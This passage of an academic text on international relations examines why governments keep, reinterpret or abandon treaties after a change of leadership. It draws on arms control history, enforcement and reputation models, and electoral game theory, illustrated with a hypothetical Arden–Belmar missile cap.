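Routine protects a treaty best when the new government only mildly dislikes it. Suppose reconsidering the missile cap would take up ministers' time and delay other plans, a loss of 3 to Arden's government. If the government would gain only 0.2 a year by leaving, its total gain at a discount factor of 0.9 is 2, and it won't reconsider. If it would gain 1 a year, as in the earlier example, the total is 10, and it will. A party that campaigned against the cap has also done much of the reconsidering before it takes office. Officials can still slow the new government down, but ministers control the officials' instructions and, within limits set by the legislature, their budgets.

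Ronald Reagan's treatment of SALT II seems at first to show the habit of compliance continuing under a president who opposed the treaty. Jimmy Carter signed the treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979, but the United States never ratified it, and Reagan attacked it in his 1980 campaign. Platt nevertheless recorded in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* that the Reagan administration kept to the treaty's terms. In June 1985 Reagan promised to keep complying if the Soviet Union showed comparable restraint. According to the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, the navy took a Poseidon missile submarine out of service that September because a new Trident submarine was about to put American forces over a treaty limit.

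Inertia doesn't fully explain this, however, because Reagan had made a fresh decision in public and attached a condition to it. He also had a self-interested reason to comply, which The New Republic's *Why to Comply* set out at the time. The Soviet Union had reached the ceiling on its total number of missiles and bombers and was dismantling old weapons as it deployed new ones, while the United States was far below the same ceiling. Even a president who disliked the treaty could see that, at least on that measure, it constrained the Soviet Union more than the United States. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the limits would no longer govern American forces, citing Soviet violations, and that November the United States exceeded them. The limits had outlasted Carter's presidency by nearly six years, and self-interest probably explains more of that than routine does.

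The treaties' own system for resolving disputes fared worse under Reagan. The United States and the Soviet Union had set up a Standing Consultative Commission, the kind of body Chayes and Chayes recommended, where officials could raise compliance questions in private. *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985 and failed to use it to resolve disputes, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The commission continued to exist, but its value depended on governments wanting it to work.

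### Changing the treaty instead of leaving it

Adaptation can save a treaty if the new government objects only to the burden. Arden and Belmar could have agreed on a lighter cap, as in the earlier example where both gained once Arden accepted 60% of its old restraint. Chayes and Chayes would expect such a bargain to hold up better than the original. They argued that when violations are widespread, the original terms probably failed to reflect the interests of "those that would be living under it". The next government will also live under the treaty, so this reasoning suggests that Arden's first president should have consulted the opposition before signing.

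If a new government rejects a treaty's purpose, adaptation may keep the treaty in force while defeating that purpose. Reagan's missile defence plan came close to this. *SDI and the Lawyers* recounts that he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative on 23 March 1983, with the aim of making the United States invulnerable to ballistic missiles. The ABM Treaty existed to prevent such defences. The administration stayed in the treaty but proposed a new, broader reading that would have allowed it to develop and test a space-based system.

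Congress insisted on the traditional reading, under which the United States could not test "components" of such a system. The Defense Department set up a special legal unit to review every planned test. The unit approved tests in which the equipment could not work as a real component, usually because it had too little power. These rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes thought the unit's lawyers applied them conscientiously, but doubted that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests justified in the same way.

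Chayes and Chayes saw the Reagan administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty as a sign of the treaty's strength, since even an administration devoted to missile defence preferred this to the greater political damage of leaving. That is fair, but the damage they had in mind was domestic, and Congress did much to hold the administration to the old reading. A president with a more willing Congress might have gone much further without withdrawing. The treaty survived Reagan and ended in 2002, after George W. Bush, who also wanted missile defences, gave notice under its exit clause.

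### The cost of explaining oneself

Having to answer to other states can deter even a lawful exit. In 1989 the members of the convention on trade in endangered species banned all commercial trade in ivory. Any member could opt out by entering a formal reservation, and Japan, a major importer, considered doing so. The United States and a group of European countries pressed it to accept the ban, and there was open talk that the other members would turn down Japan's offer to host their next conference if it refused. Japan gave way on the last day of the meeting. The head of its environment agency said Japan wanted to avoid isolation.

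Chayes and Chayes acknowledged that the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, so shame was not the only pressure. Japan's objection was also to the burden, since it stood to lose a trade of fairly minor national importance and did not object to the survival of elephants. Such pressure works only if it outweighs what a government gains by leaving. Arden's new government would gain 10 in total, so a loss of 4 from a diplomatic row would not deter it, though the same loss would easily have deterred a government that stood to gain only 2.

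Jawboning also works by exposing conduct that a government would rather hide or excuse. Arden's president told voters about the plan to leave, so there is nothing to expose. At the end of the process, the government would have to choose between conforming and open rejection, but the president has already chosen rejection and won an election on it.

Foreign criticism might even help such a leader at home. Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty*, complained that Chayes and Chayes's approach favours "transnational scientific and cultural elites" and has an "anti-democratic blind spot". A politician elected to leave a treaty could say much the same, since the diplomats, experts and campaigners who do the persuading do not answer to the country's voters. Chayes and Chayes did give legislatures and the public a role, but mainly in shaping a country's position before it signs. Persuasion would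 probably have had a better chance in Arden at that stage, before the opposition had promised to bring the missiles back.

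## The enforcement account: depth, penalties and who pays for leaving

Chayes and Chayes argued from the observation that states usually keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes a breach. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted this but doubted that it showed punishment to be unimportant. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken. If demanding treaties need penalties that governments dislike imposing, governments will mostly sign undemanding treaties. Compliance will then be high and punishment rare, but this won't show what would hold a state to a treaty like Arden's.

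Downs and colleagues explained the mistake with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to show that rehearsals are a waste of money. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut none, and hears few mistakes in either. But orchestras that rarely rehearse may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, who is easier to play, so she can't learn much about rehearsals by counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

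A treaty's *depth* is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggested two rough benchmarks, the policy in force at signing and the trend in the years before. If a country's emissions have been falling by 2% a year, for example, a treaty that requires a 10% cut over five years looks fairly deep compared with the policy at signing but very shallow compared with the trend.

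### Why deeper treaties need larger penalties

Downs and colleagues worked out the link between depth and punishment in a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. Each government gains when the other lowers its tariff, but would rather keep its own high. Larger agreed cuts increase both the benefits of the treaty and the gains from cheating, but the gains from cheating grow faster. If one country cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a fixed number of periods.

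With a discount factor of 0.95, a two-period suspension is enough to enforce a 5% tariff cut. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, and even a permanent one cannot enforce a cut of more than 37.19%. These figures depend on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues assumed, but the general result holds as long as the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperation as cuts get larger.

To deter cheating, the penalty has to match what the cheater gains, which may be quite different from what the victim loses. If Arden gains 5 from a breach and Belmar loses 1, a penalty of 1 would be proportionate to Belmar's loss but too small to deter Arden. Downs and colleagues accepted that fairness might call for such a penalty, but thought deterrence had to take priority.

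They had in mind punishment by individual states, which could retaliate alone, hold back on another agreement the violator wanted, or let their own courts enforce the treaty. They did not expect a world court or police force to punish violators and, like most managerial writers, suspected that formal international sanctions were too hard to organise.

### Arms control, trade and tankers

Downs and colleagues took several examples of shallow treaties from American arms agreements. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 froze launchers for land-based long-range missiles at the number each side already had or was building. It let both sides add submarine missiles and did little to stop them improving their weapons. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads to rise by 40% by 1985, and total nuclear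 weapons to rise by 50–70%. If this account is right, Reagan's long observance of SALT II is weaker evidence of habit or obligation than it first seems, because the treaty allowed much of what both sides were planning.

The INF Treaty and START are harder for the enforcement account to explain. START cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30% and warheads by 40%, and neither treaty provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues were inclined to count them as deep agreements that needed little punishment. They also questioned using past Soviet arms production as the benchmark for depth, because it showed what a political system that no longer existed would have done. Nobody, they argued, would measure NATO's depth by comparing West Germany's conduct with Germany's during the Second World War.

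Both treaties, however, date from before the Soviet Union collapsed. And if a critic can call any deep, unenforced treaty shallow by saying the government had changed its mind, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

Trade provides better evidence, because the rules in one policy area became stricter over several decades. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling and any retaliation, and the members authorised sanctions only once. The Uruguay Round of negotiations then cut trade barriers much further and created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its members now approve rulings and retaliation automatically unless all of them object, and dispute panels must finish within eighteen months. European governments likewise gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish breaches when they deepened their union in the Maastricht Treaty. Governments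 adopted deeper rules and stronger penalties together, but this doesn't prove that the rules would have failed without the penalties, because governments keener on free trade than their predecessors might have wanted both.

Downs and colleagues also looked for deliberate violations, since Chayes and Chayes had blamed most breaches on ambiguity, weak capacity or the time needed to comply. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about 20% larger than announced. None of Chayes and Chayes's explanations fits these cases well, because navies know the size of their own ships. In GATT, the most conspicuous cause of violations was pressure from domestic industries that wanted protection.

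They even reinterpreted one of the managerial school's favourite successes, the rule requiring separate ballast tanks on oil tankers. Ports could inspect a ship's tanks, and could also detain the ship or turn it away if it lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator some $20,000, far more than the usual fine. Inspection and punishment worked together, so the case is a poor example of either account alone.

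### How the managerial school can answer

Managerial writers object to punishment on practical grounds. Suspending a treaty can harm members that have kept it while barely hurting the violator. Only major powers can impose serious sanctions, so weaker states have reason to see them as bullying, and one act of retaliation may set off many more. These are good reasons to expect little punishment, but they don't show that deep treaties can do without it. Downs and colleagues could reply that these same objections explain why deep treaties are rare.

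Arms control might also be a special case, because rivals preparing for war have unusually strong reasons to cheat. Downs and colleagues answered this objection with the example of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of the reductions in emissions came before ratification, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler had concluded that the protocol formalized cuts that polluters were ready to make anyway. Chayes and Chayes might still say that this mild first step helped governments agree on the stricter limits that followed.

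Downs and colleagues themselves thought that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics had done more for cooperation and compliance than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They set these causes aside because policymakers know little about how to produce such changes and more about how to make threats. But if a change in domestic politics can make penalties unnecessary, it can also make existing penalties too weak.

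The criticism of compliance statistics is convincing, and it applies to any treaty record that doesn't account for depth. The claim that stronger penalties would bring deeper cooperation rests on the tariff model and a handful of cases. Downs and colleagues admitted that nobody could list all the treaties states might have signed and check which would have needed enforcement.

### A penalty sized for the signing government

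Downs and colleagues treat depth as a property of a treaty, but what a state would do without the treaty depends on who governs it. Suppose Arden's first president had planned to scrap 180 of the country's 300 missiles anyway because they were obsolete. A cap of 100 would then require scrapping only 20 more. A successor who would otherwise keep all 300 has to scrap 200 under the same cap. The treaty has become ten times as deep without anyone amending it, so on the enforcement account it needs a much larger penalty.

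The missile game shows how quickly the necessary penalty can grow. An earlier calculation dealt with a successor who would rather have no cap, and whom only an outside penalty could hold. The successors here still want the cap, but less than the signing government did. Belmar's restraint is worth b = 4 a year to all of them, and they differ only in c, the cost they attach to their own. If Arden cheats, Belmar suspends cooperation for n years and then resumes it. Arden gains c at once and loses b − c in each year of the suspension, so with δ = 0.9 it complies if

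c ≤ (b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

| Government in Arden | Cost of its own restraint (c) | Yearly value of the cap (b − c) | Suspension needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing government | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| Mildly reluctant successor | 3 | 1 | 4 years |
| Reluctant successor | 3.5 | 0.5 | 15 years |
| Very reluctant successor | 3.7 | 0.3 | No length is enough |

A two-year suspension of cooperation deters the signing government from cheating, but it doesn't deter any of the successors. They gain more by cheating and lose less when cooperation stops.

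Arden and Belmar could write a fifteen-year suspension into the treaty, but carrying it out would also deprive Belmar of the benefits of the cap. If Arden offered after three years to start again, Belmar would be tempted to accept, and a government in Arden that foresaw this would not believe the threat of another twelve years. The signing governments may also prefer weak penalties. Downs and colleagues suspected that leaders keep trade penalties low because they expect an industry at home to demand protection one day and want to be able to breach the agreement without a heavy penalty.

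### Punishing the leader who cheated

A penalty that ends when the guilty leader loses office might avoid some of these difficulties. American presidents often declare that they have no quarrel with a country's people, only with its leader, as Bill Clinton did about Yugoslavia in 1999. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith started from this distinction and asked what would happen if states refused to cooperate with a leader who had cheated but resumed cooperation with the next one.

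In their first model, mutual cooperation is worth 3 a year to each country and mutual cheating 2. A country that cheats while its partner complies gets 4, and its partner gets 1. If partners punish the whole country for ever, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least

(4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

Now suppose partners punish only the leader, and citizens can replace a leader at some cost. After a breach, citizens can recover cooperation, worth 3 − 2 = 1 a year, by electing someone else. At δ = 0.9, all the future years of recovered cooperation are worth 9, so citizens dismiss the leader if doing so costs them less than 9. A leader who foresees this stands to lose office as well. If holding office is worth 10 a year, a leader complies when

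δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 + 10 − 3) = 1/11.

Even a very impatient leader will therefore comply. The citizens may have wanted the breach and benefited from it, but they still have reason to dismiss the leader afterwards, because doing so restores cooperation with their partner. The partner also gains from the new start, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. This requires that citizens in both countries can easily remove their leaders. If either leader is secure in office, the threshold goes back to 1/2.

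Nobody cheats in this model, so it cannot show how relations break down and recover. McGillivray and Smith (2008), in *Punishing the Prince*, added temptations that vary from year to year and leaders who may die. Each year unfolds as follows:

1. Each leader learns privately how much extra cheating would bring that year.
2. Both leaders decide whether to cooperate or cheat.
3. The citizens of each country see the result and decide whether to pay the cost of replacing their leader.
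4. Each leader who remains faces a fixed chance of dying or losing office for reasons that have nothing to do with the agreement.

Leaders cooperate as long as neither has cheated before and that year's temptation to cheat is below a cut-off. Once either has cheated, both refuse to cooperate until the leader who cheated leaves office. That leader's successor starts with a clean record.

The cut-off depends heavily on whether citizens can remove the leader. Suppose that δ = 0.9, that office is again worth 10 a year, and that a leader has a 90% chance of surviving each year. Next year counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of this year, and all future years together count for 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3 years. A leader whom citizens cannot remove loses only the benefit of cooperation, 1 a year, and will cheat if the temptation exceeds about 4.3. A leader whom they would dismiss for cheating loses both cooperation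 and office, 3 + 10 = 13 a year, and will cheat only if the temptation exceeds about 55. These sums ignore the chance that either leader cheats later, which the full model includes. If temptations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, as in the book's examples, the first leader cheats about once in 70 years and the second practically never.

Jordan's relations with the Gulf states show the pattern McGillivray and Smith had in mind. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed.

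Trade figures give broader but indirect support. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (2004) reports that trade stays fairly constant when leaders change in democracies but not in autocracies. According to McGillivray and Smith, new leaders in autocracies usually reduce trade because they favour different industries, but increase it if relations had already collapsed. Turnover can therefore also restore cooperation. However, traders respond to many things besides broken promises, and the recovery appears mainly in autocracies, where leaders rarely lose office because voters want a treaty restored.

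### A leader elected to leave

Leader-specific punishment relies on citizens who value cooperation, and McGillivray and Smith assume that everyone in a country values it equally. The voters who elected Arden's new president to end the cap think they are better off by 1 a year without Belmar's cooperation. The model's calculation showed citizens gaining 9 by dismissing a cheat, but these voters would lose 9 by dismissing their president, so they would keep the president even if a new election cost nothing. Other citizens in Arden may want the cap back, but most of them probably voted against the president already.

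The president may not mind exclusion either, so Belmar would again need a penalty from outside the missile agreement, such as refusing a trade deal.

Lawful exit is a further difficulty for the model, in which a leader earns punishment by cheating while the partner still cooperates. If Arden gives notice and both countries drop their restraint on the same day, Arden's president has not cheated in this sense, so the strategy does not require Belmar to punish anyone. Belmar could treat withdrawal as an offence, but it would then be punishing Arden for using a right that Belmar had granted.

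Giving the next leader a clean slate may also reduce what the state loses by leaving. Suppose that other countries respond to Arden's exit by withholding deals worth 1.5 a year. If they did this for ever, Arden would lose 15 in total, more than the 10 it gains by being free of the cap for good, so it would stay. If they stop when the president leaves office after four years, Arden loses only about 5.2. By then it has its missiles, and its new government may see little reason to scrap them once good relations are restored. Partners could avoid this by requiring the successor to rejoin before they restore the deals, but they would then be punishing the state for a policy rather than the leader who chose it.

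McGillivray and Smith also assume, for mathematical convenience, that a leader who loses office never returns, though Donald Trump lost office in January 2021 and regained it four years later. They leave for later research whether partners should hold an individual, a coalition or a whole party responsible. In Arden, where the whole opposition was against the cap, replacing the president with a party colleague might change very little.

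### What leaving has cost

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, studied what happens to states that leave international organisations. They found that after an exit, a country was seen as a greater political risk and investors had less confidence in it. It was also less likely to win an elected seat on the United Nations Security Council, and other states became less likely to sign treaties with it. The damage to its reputation varied with how well regarded the country and the organisation had been before the exit.

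States that left suffered limited material losses on average. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested for these losses in economic organisations, which make up more than half of the total, and had expected the result. States tend to leave when they have little to lose, they can often replace what they lose with other arrangements, and some gain from being outside. The first reason closely resembles the orchestra problem. If the states that expected heavy losses stayed in, the average loss among those that left will understate what the others would have lost by leaving.

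Investors' reactions are also hard to interpret. Investors might lose confidence in a country because it left an organisation, or because the same new government has alarming plans for taxes and foreign companies. In the second case, the country would have lost much of that confidence even if it had stayed.

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) tests more carefully whether exit itself does the harm. The study covers 2,579 multilateral treaties recorded by the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. During that time there were 572 cases in which a state left a treaty while others stayed. Schmidt concentrated on the 222 in which the state was the first to leave, because one exit often prompts others.

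The method, called difference-in-differences, compares states that belonged to the abandoned treaty with similar states that did not. Schmidt counted how many other treaties the states in each group joined that already included the leaver. In Schmidt's illustration, the treaty's remaining members join an average of 1.5 such treaties before the exit and 0.5 after it, a fall of 1. The average for non-members falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. The extra fall of 0.5 among members is the estimated effect of the exit. In the real data, Schmidt matched the two groups on factors including earlier cooperation with the leaver, trade, power and level of democracy.

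After a country left a treaty, the other members' rate of joining treaties with it fell by an average of 7.9% over seven years, relative to non-members. The drop was 5.3% after one year and reached 9.8% after four. The 25 or so members of an average treaty would normally have made about 368 ratifications of treaties with that country over the seven years, but together they made about 339. Non-members did not noticeably change their behaviour.

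Schmidt checked whether relations were already getting worse before each exit by pretending that the exit had happened two years earlier, and found no drop at the false date. This makes a long decline in relations an unlikely explanation for the main result, but it does not rule out a dispute that broke out at the same time as the exit.

States that left a treaty lost more cooperation when their exit directly harmed other members. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced later cooperation on human rights and the environment, while exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a weaker effect outside their own fields. Major powers lost more cooperation than minor ones, perhaps because their exits attract more attention. Nearly all the exits followed the treaty's timetable, so states seem to resent even lawful exits.

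Non-members did not react, which is surprising if leaving gives a state a general reputation for unreliability, since everyone can see an exit. Schmidt concluded that leaving damages particular relationships. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report a wider reaction, including among investors and the governments that vote in Security Council elections. These results may be compatible. A government loses almost nothing by voting against a country, but it gives up the benefits of a useful treaty if it stays out because that country is a member.

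Circumstances can reduce the penalty. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, found that states were more willing to ally with a country that had broken an earlier alliance when many others were doing the same than with one that had done so in easier times. A government that wants to leave may therefore benefit from waiting until others leave too. Powerful states may also have less to fear from exclusion. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals by economically powerful states seemed to help organisations survive, often because the organisation reformed or the state came back.

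For Arden, the effect Schmidt measured would be a weak deterrent. The government gains 10 by leaving the cap, so losing 7.9% of the value of its future treaties would outweigh that gain only if those treaties were worth more than about 127. The estimate also may not apply well here, since it comes from multilateral treaties and only nine of the 222 exits were from security agreements. Leaving a two-country missile treaty could anger the partner much more, but there would be no other members to anger.

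### Whether the blame outlasts the leader

France's break with NATO in 1966 looks like leader-specific punishment. Charles de Gaulle had said in 1958 that he would quit NATO if he governed France. In March 1966 he announced that France would leave the agreement that gave allied forces their legal basis for being in France, which forced NATO to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid reprisals, but they pressed West Germany to offer terms that France could not accept for keeping French troops on German soil.

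Schmidt found that NATO members joined fewer multilateral treaties with France after 1966, compared with states outside the alliance. The gap lasted until about 1970 and had closed by 1972. De Gaulle resigned in 1969 and died the following year, and many allied officials had assumed they could wait for him to go. McGillivray and Smith's theory would predict much the same pattern.

The other exits do not follow the French pattern. Schmidt first checked that leaving a treaty does not itself make a change of leader more likely, then divided the cases by whether the state that left had such a change within six years. Other members reduced their cooperation by similar amounts in both groups. On this evidence, they usually continue to blame the state after its leader changes. France is an exception, perhaps because its allies identified the policy so closely with de Gaulle.

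This comparison is the most direct evidence on the question, but it only partly separates the state's reputation from the leader's. It counts any new leader, including one from the same party who supported the exit. Partners have little reason to forgive a government that keeps its predecessor's policy, so their continued coolness could be a response to that policy rather than lasting distrust of the state. A stricter test would compare successors who rejoined the treaty, or tried to, with successors who stayed out. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's measures, such as risk ratings and Security Council votes, apply to countries, so they cannot by themselves show whether investors and diplomats distrusted the country or the people then running it.

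## The electoral account: bargaining when the next government may disagree

Lost treaties and nervous investors can hurt Arden only after its new government has acted. But Arden's opinion polls were public while the missile cap was being negotiated, so both governments could see that a party opposed to the cap might inherit it. According to the electoral account, this foresight shapes what governments sign. Negotiators may choose terms that a successor would keep or terms that help one party win the election, and these are often different.

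### From public debt to treaties

The idea came from research on government borrowing. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit*, imagined a conservative government that expects a free-spending rival to replace it. It cannot control the rival's budget, but by borrowing now it can leave the rival with a debt to service and less to spend. Alesina and Tabellini (1990), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt*, modeled two parties that disagree about what the state should buy. A party that wants schools and expects a successor that wants tanks has reason to borrow for schools today, because the successor will repay some of the debt with money it would have spent on tanks.

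A treaty is a looser constraint, since a successor can often leave it or ask for new terms. Smith and Hayes (1997), in *The Shadow of the Polls*, modeled this as what they called a reversion-point game, in which a deal lasts only as long as both sides support it. Governments sign knowing how the deal will affect later renegotiation. Earlier models had mostly treated domestic politics as a vote on whether to ratify, but in this game voters choose a party. Smith and Hayes worked out what would happen to a given deal after an election, but not which deals governments would sign beforehand, which later models took up.

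### A treaty that only one party would keep

Democracies have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, most without effective penalties. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) argued that incumbents may prefer such weak agreements, because a treaty that only one political party would keep gives voters a reason to prefer the incumbent.

Suppose Arden's power stations pollute Belmar's air. Cleaning them up would cost 2 by the Green party's reckoning, 7 by the Brown party's and 4 by the median voter's, the voter in the middle who decides a close election. Nobody in Arden would clean up without a treaty. The game has three steps:

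1. Arden's government and Belmar agree on the sanction Arden will suffer if it does not clean up. Belmar can pay Arden's government for signing, so they choose whatever sanction gives the two of them the largest expected total.
2. Arden's voters, who know the sanction, elect Green or Brown. Other issues also affect the vote.
3. The winner cleans up if this costs it no more than the sanction. Otherwise it accepts the sanction.

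| Sanction | Green government | Brown government | Median voter's cost under Green | Median voter's cost under Brown | Party helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts sanction | Accepts sanction | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 3 | Cleans up | Accepts sanction | 4 | 3 | Brown |
| 5 | Cleans up | Accepts sanction | 4 | 5 | Green |
| 8 | Cleans up | Cleans up | 4 | 4 | Neither |

A sanction of 1 changes nobody's behaviour. A sanction of 8 makes a *strong treaty*, which either party would carry out, so voters have no reason to care which of them inherits it. Sanctions of 3 and 5 make *weak treaties*, which Green would carry out and Brown would not. The median voter would rather suffer a sanction of 3 than pay for the clean-up, and so leans towards Brown, but would rather clean up than suffer a sanction of 5, and so leans towards Green.

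Each party can therefore pick a weak treaty that suits it. A Green incumbent does best with a sanction just under 7, the highest that Brown would still defy, because the median voter then expects to lose almost 3 by electing Brown. A Brown incumbent does best with a sanction of 2, just enough to make Green comply, because the median voter then saves 2 by electing Brown.

Whether this is worth doing depends on how much a party values office. Suppose that clean air is worth 10 to Belmar, that imposing the sanction neither harms nor benefits Belmar, and that the election is otherwise even. Suppose also that each 1 of advantage a party offers the median voter raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. With a strong treaty, a Green incumbent and Belmar together gain 10 − 2 = 8, and Green has a 50% chance of re-election. With a sanction just under 7, Green's chance rises to about 80%,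 but there is a 20% chance that Brown wins and Arden suffers the sanction. The expected joint gain is then 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 7 = 5. Green gives up 3 to raise its chance of winning by 30 points, which is worthwhile if it values office at more than 10. The same calculation for a Brown incumbent gives a threshold of 17.5.

A weak treaty can be the best choice only if politicians value office and voters take the treaty into account. A government that values office enough will sign even when no treaty is worth having. If clean air were worth only 1 to Belmar, which is less than the clean-up would cost anyone, a Green incumbent who valued office at more than about 7.3 would still prefer a weak treaty to none.

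The model also applies to treaties with no agreed sanctions. Governments can invest in technology that makes the clean-up cheaper, which affects compliance much as a sanction does. A Green incumbent seeking votes wants the sanction and the saving from technology to add up to just under 7. If bad publicity for non-compliance amounts to a sanction of 1 on Arden, the government invests enough to save almost 6. If the publicity becomes harsher and the sanction rises to 3, the government invests only enough to save almost 4, and compliance does not improve.

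Electoral motives also raise the target. When governments can choose how much to clean up, negotiators who expect Brown to do only part of the promised cleanup set a higher amount to compensate. The gap between the promised amount and what Brown would deliver widens as holding office becomes more valuable.

### Kyoto and the statistical test

Battaglini and Harstad found this pattern in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The American delegation first aimed to hold emissions at their 1990 level because it expected resistance in the Senate. After Vice President Al Gore took charge, the delegation accepted a 7% cut. One senior participant said that Gore, who planned to run for president in 2000, expected climate policy to win votes. Gore lost, and George W. Bush's administration dropped the plan to ratify. Conservative governments could act like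 the Brown incumbent. Australia's conservative government signed the protocol in 1998 and put off ratification until it left office. Labor ratified it in December 2007, after winning power.

After elections, these governments mostly behaved as the model predicts. The American case fits the mechanism less well. The United States faced no penalty under a protocol it had not ratified, so voters in 2000 were not choosing between a clean-up and a sanction. Gore's wish to look green would explain the target even if no one had calculated which party would comply.

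Battaglini and Harstad ran a broader test, checking which of 151 countries signed each of 31 environmental treaties within five years of its opening. The treaties opened between 1976 and 2001. Democracies were more likely to sign under every set of controls the study used. This agrees with the theory, but democracies may sign more treaties simply because their voters care more about pollution.

They then tested whether treaties achieve less in democracies, using seven air-pollution treaties and carbon dioxide emissions in 143 countries between 1960 and 2011. Comparisons between countries suggested that treaties reduced emissions more in democracies, which contradicts the theory. The result reversed when they compared each country with itself over time. Each extra treaty was associated with emissions about 16% lower in non-democracies and 5% lower in democracies.

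The second method is better because it removes lasting differences between countries, such as the quality of their courts. But 16% is suspiciously large for treaties that mostly targeted sulphur and other pollutants, so something else was probably reducing emissions too. The test also compares democracies with other regimes, while the model is about ambitious politicians in competitive elections. Comparing treaties signed before close elections with treaties signed by governments sure of winning would test the model more directly. Battaglini and Harstad call the evidence preliminary.

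### Pledges meant for a rival to carry out

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target for reducing emissions, and the main penalty for missing it is criticism from abroad. In *Shaming Paris*, Melnick and Smith (2025) modelled a government that sets such a target before an election and leaves the winner to decide how much to cut emissions.

In one numerical example, a Green government's ideal effort is 1 and a Brown government's is 0.5. A party that misses the target suffers a shaming cost. If this cost is 0.25, Brown will carry out any target up to 1. A Green incumbent that cares only about policy can therefore set the target at 1 and get the effort it wants whoever wins the election. If the shaming cost is only 0.0625, Brown will carry out a target of at most 0.75, so Green sets that instead.

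A Brown incumbent that cares only about winning may choose a much higher target. With a shaming cost of 0.5, Green would carry out a target as high as 2 to avoid criticism, while Brown would make its usual effort of 0.5 and accept the criticism. A median voter whose costs are midway between the parties' gets a net benefit of about 0.3 from Brown's effort and a net loss of 1 from Green's. Brown therefore sets the target at 2 so that voters will expect a loss if Green wins. Stronger shaming makes this tactic more effective because Green would then carry out an even higher target.

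Melnick and Smith illustrate the tension with Britain. In December 2020 Boris Johnson's Conservative government pledged to cut emissions by 68% from 1990 levels by 2030. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, also a Conservative, delayed the ban on new petrol cars and the phase-out of gas boilers, hoping to present Labour as the costlier choice. Other issues dominated the 2024 election, which Labour won easily. Sunak's change of course resembles the second stage of the model, but there is no sign that Johnson set the target as a trap for Labour.

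### Inherited terms as a starting point

In Battaglini and Harstad's model, a new government can comply with the treaty or incur the sanction, but it cannot renegotiate. Buisseret and Bernhardt studied a case in which leaving carries no penalty and any new government can try to renegotiate. The inherited terms stay in force unless both sides agree to change them or one side leaves.

Suppose Arden caps its missiles, and Belmar gives Arden trade concessions in return instead of limiting its own missiles. The cap is worth 10 a year to Belmar. Arden's friendly party puts the loss from the cap at 2, its hostile party at 8 and its median voter at 3. Before the election, the friendly government accepts concessions worth 4.

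If the friendly party wins again, it gains 2 by keeping the deal. It would like a higher payment, but Belmar knows it will stay anyway and refuses to pay more. If the hostile party wins, it would lose 4 by staying, so Belmar believes its threat to leave. Belmar would pay up to 10 to keep the cap, and the new price will be between 8 and 10, depending on who makes the offer. The median voter gets 4 − 3 = 1 under the friendly party and at least 8 − 3 = 5 under the hostile one. A voter who wants to keep the deal may therefore vote for the hostile party.

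The risk for this voter is that costs can rise after the election. If a border scare adds 3 to everyone's cost, the cap costs the hostile party 11, more than Belmar would pay, and the deal ends. The friendly party's cost is now 5, so it too can credibly threaten to leave, which lets it get a higher price and keep the cap in place.

Buisseret and Bernhardt showed that, if such shocks are evenly spread over a wide range, the voter balances the two considerations by preferring a government that puts the cap's cost at the voter's own cost plus the gain that Belmar still keeps. With concessions of 4, Belmar keeps 6, so the voter wants a government that puts the cost at 3 + 6 = 9. The hostile party, at 8, is closer to this than the friendly one, at 2. If Belmar had conceded 9 at the start, the voter would want a government at 3 + 1 = 4, and the friendly party would be closer. The vote switches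 to the friendly party when the concessions pass 8. A generous early deal leaves little for a tough negotiator to win, which makes the friendly party the safer choice.

If voters ignored the cap, the risk of turnover would not affect whether the governments signed. They would sign whenever the agreement offered a joint gain before the election, and Belmar would keep all of that gain. In the basic repeated game, by contrast, the risk of a hostile successor can ruin a deal both governments want. The results differ because Belmar here pays only when Arden performs, so neither side can cheat.

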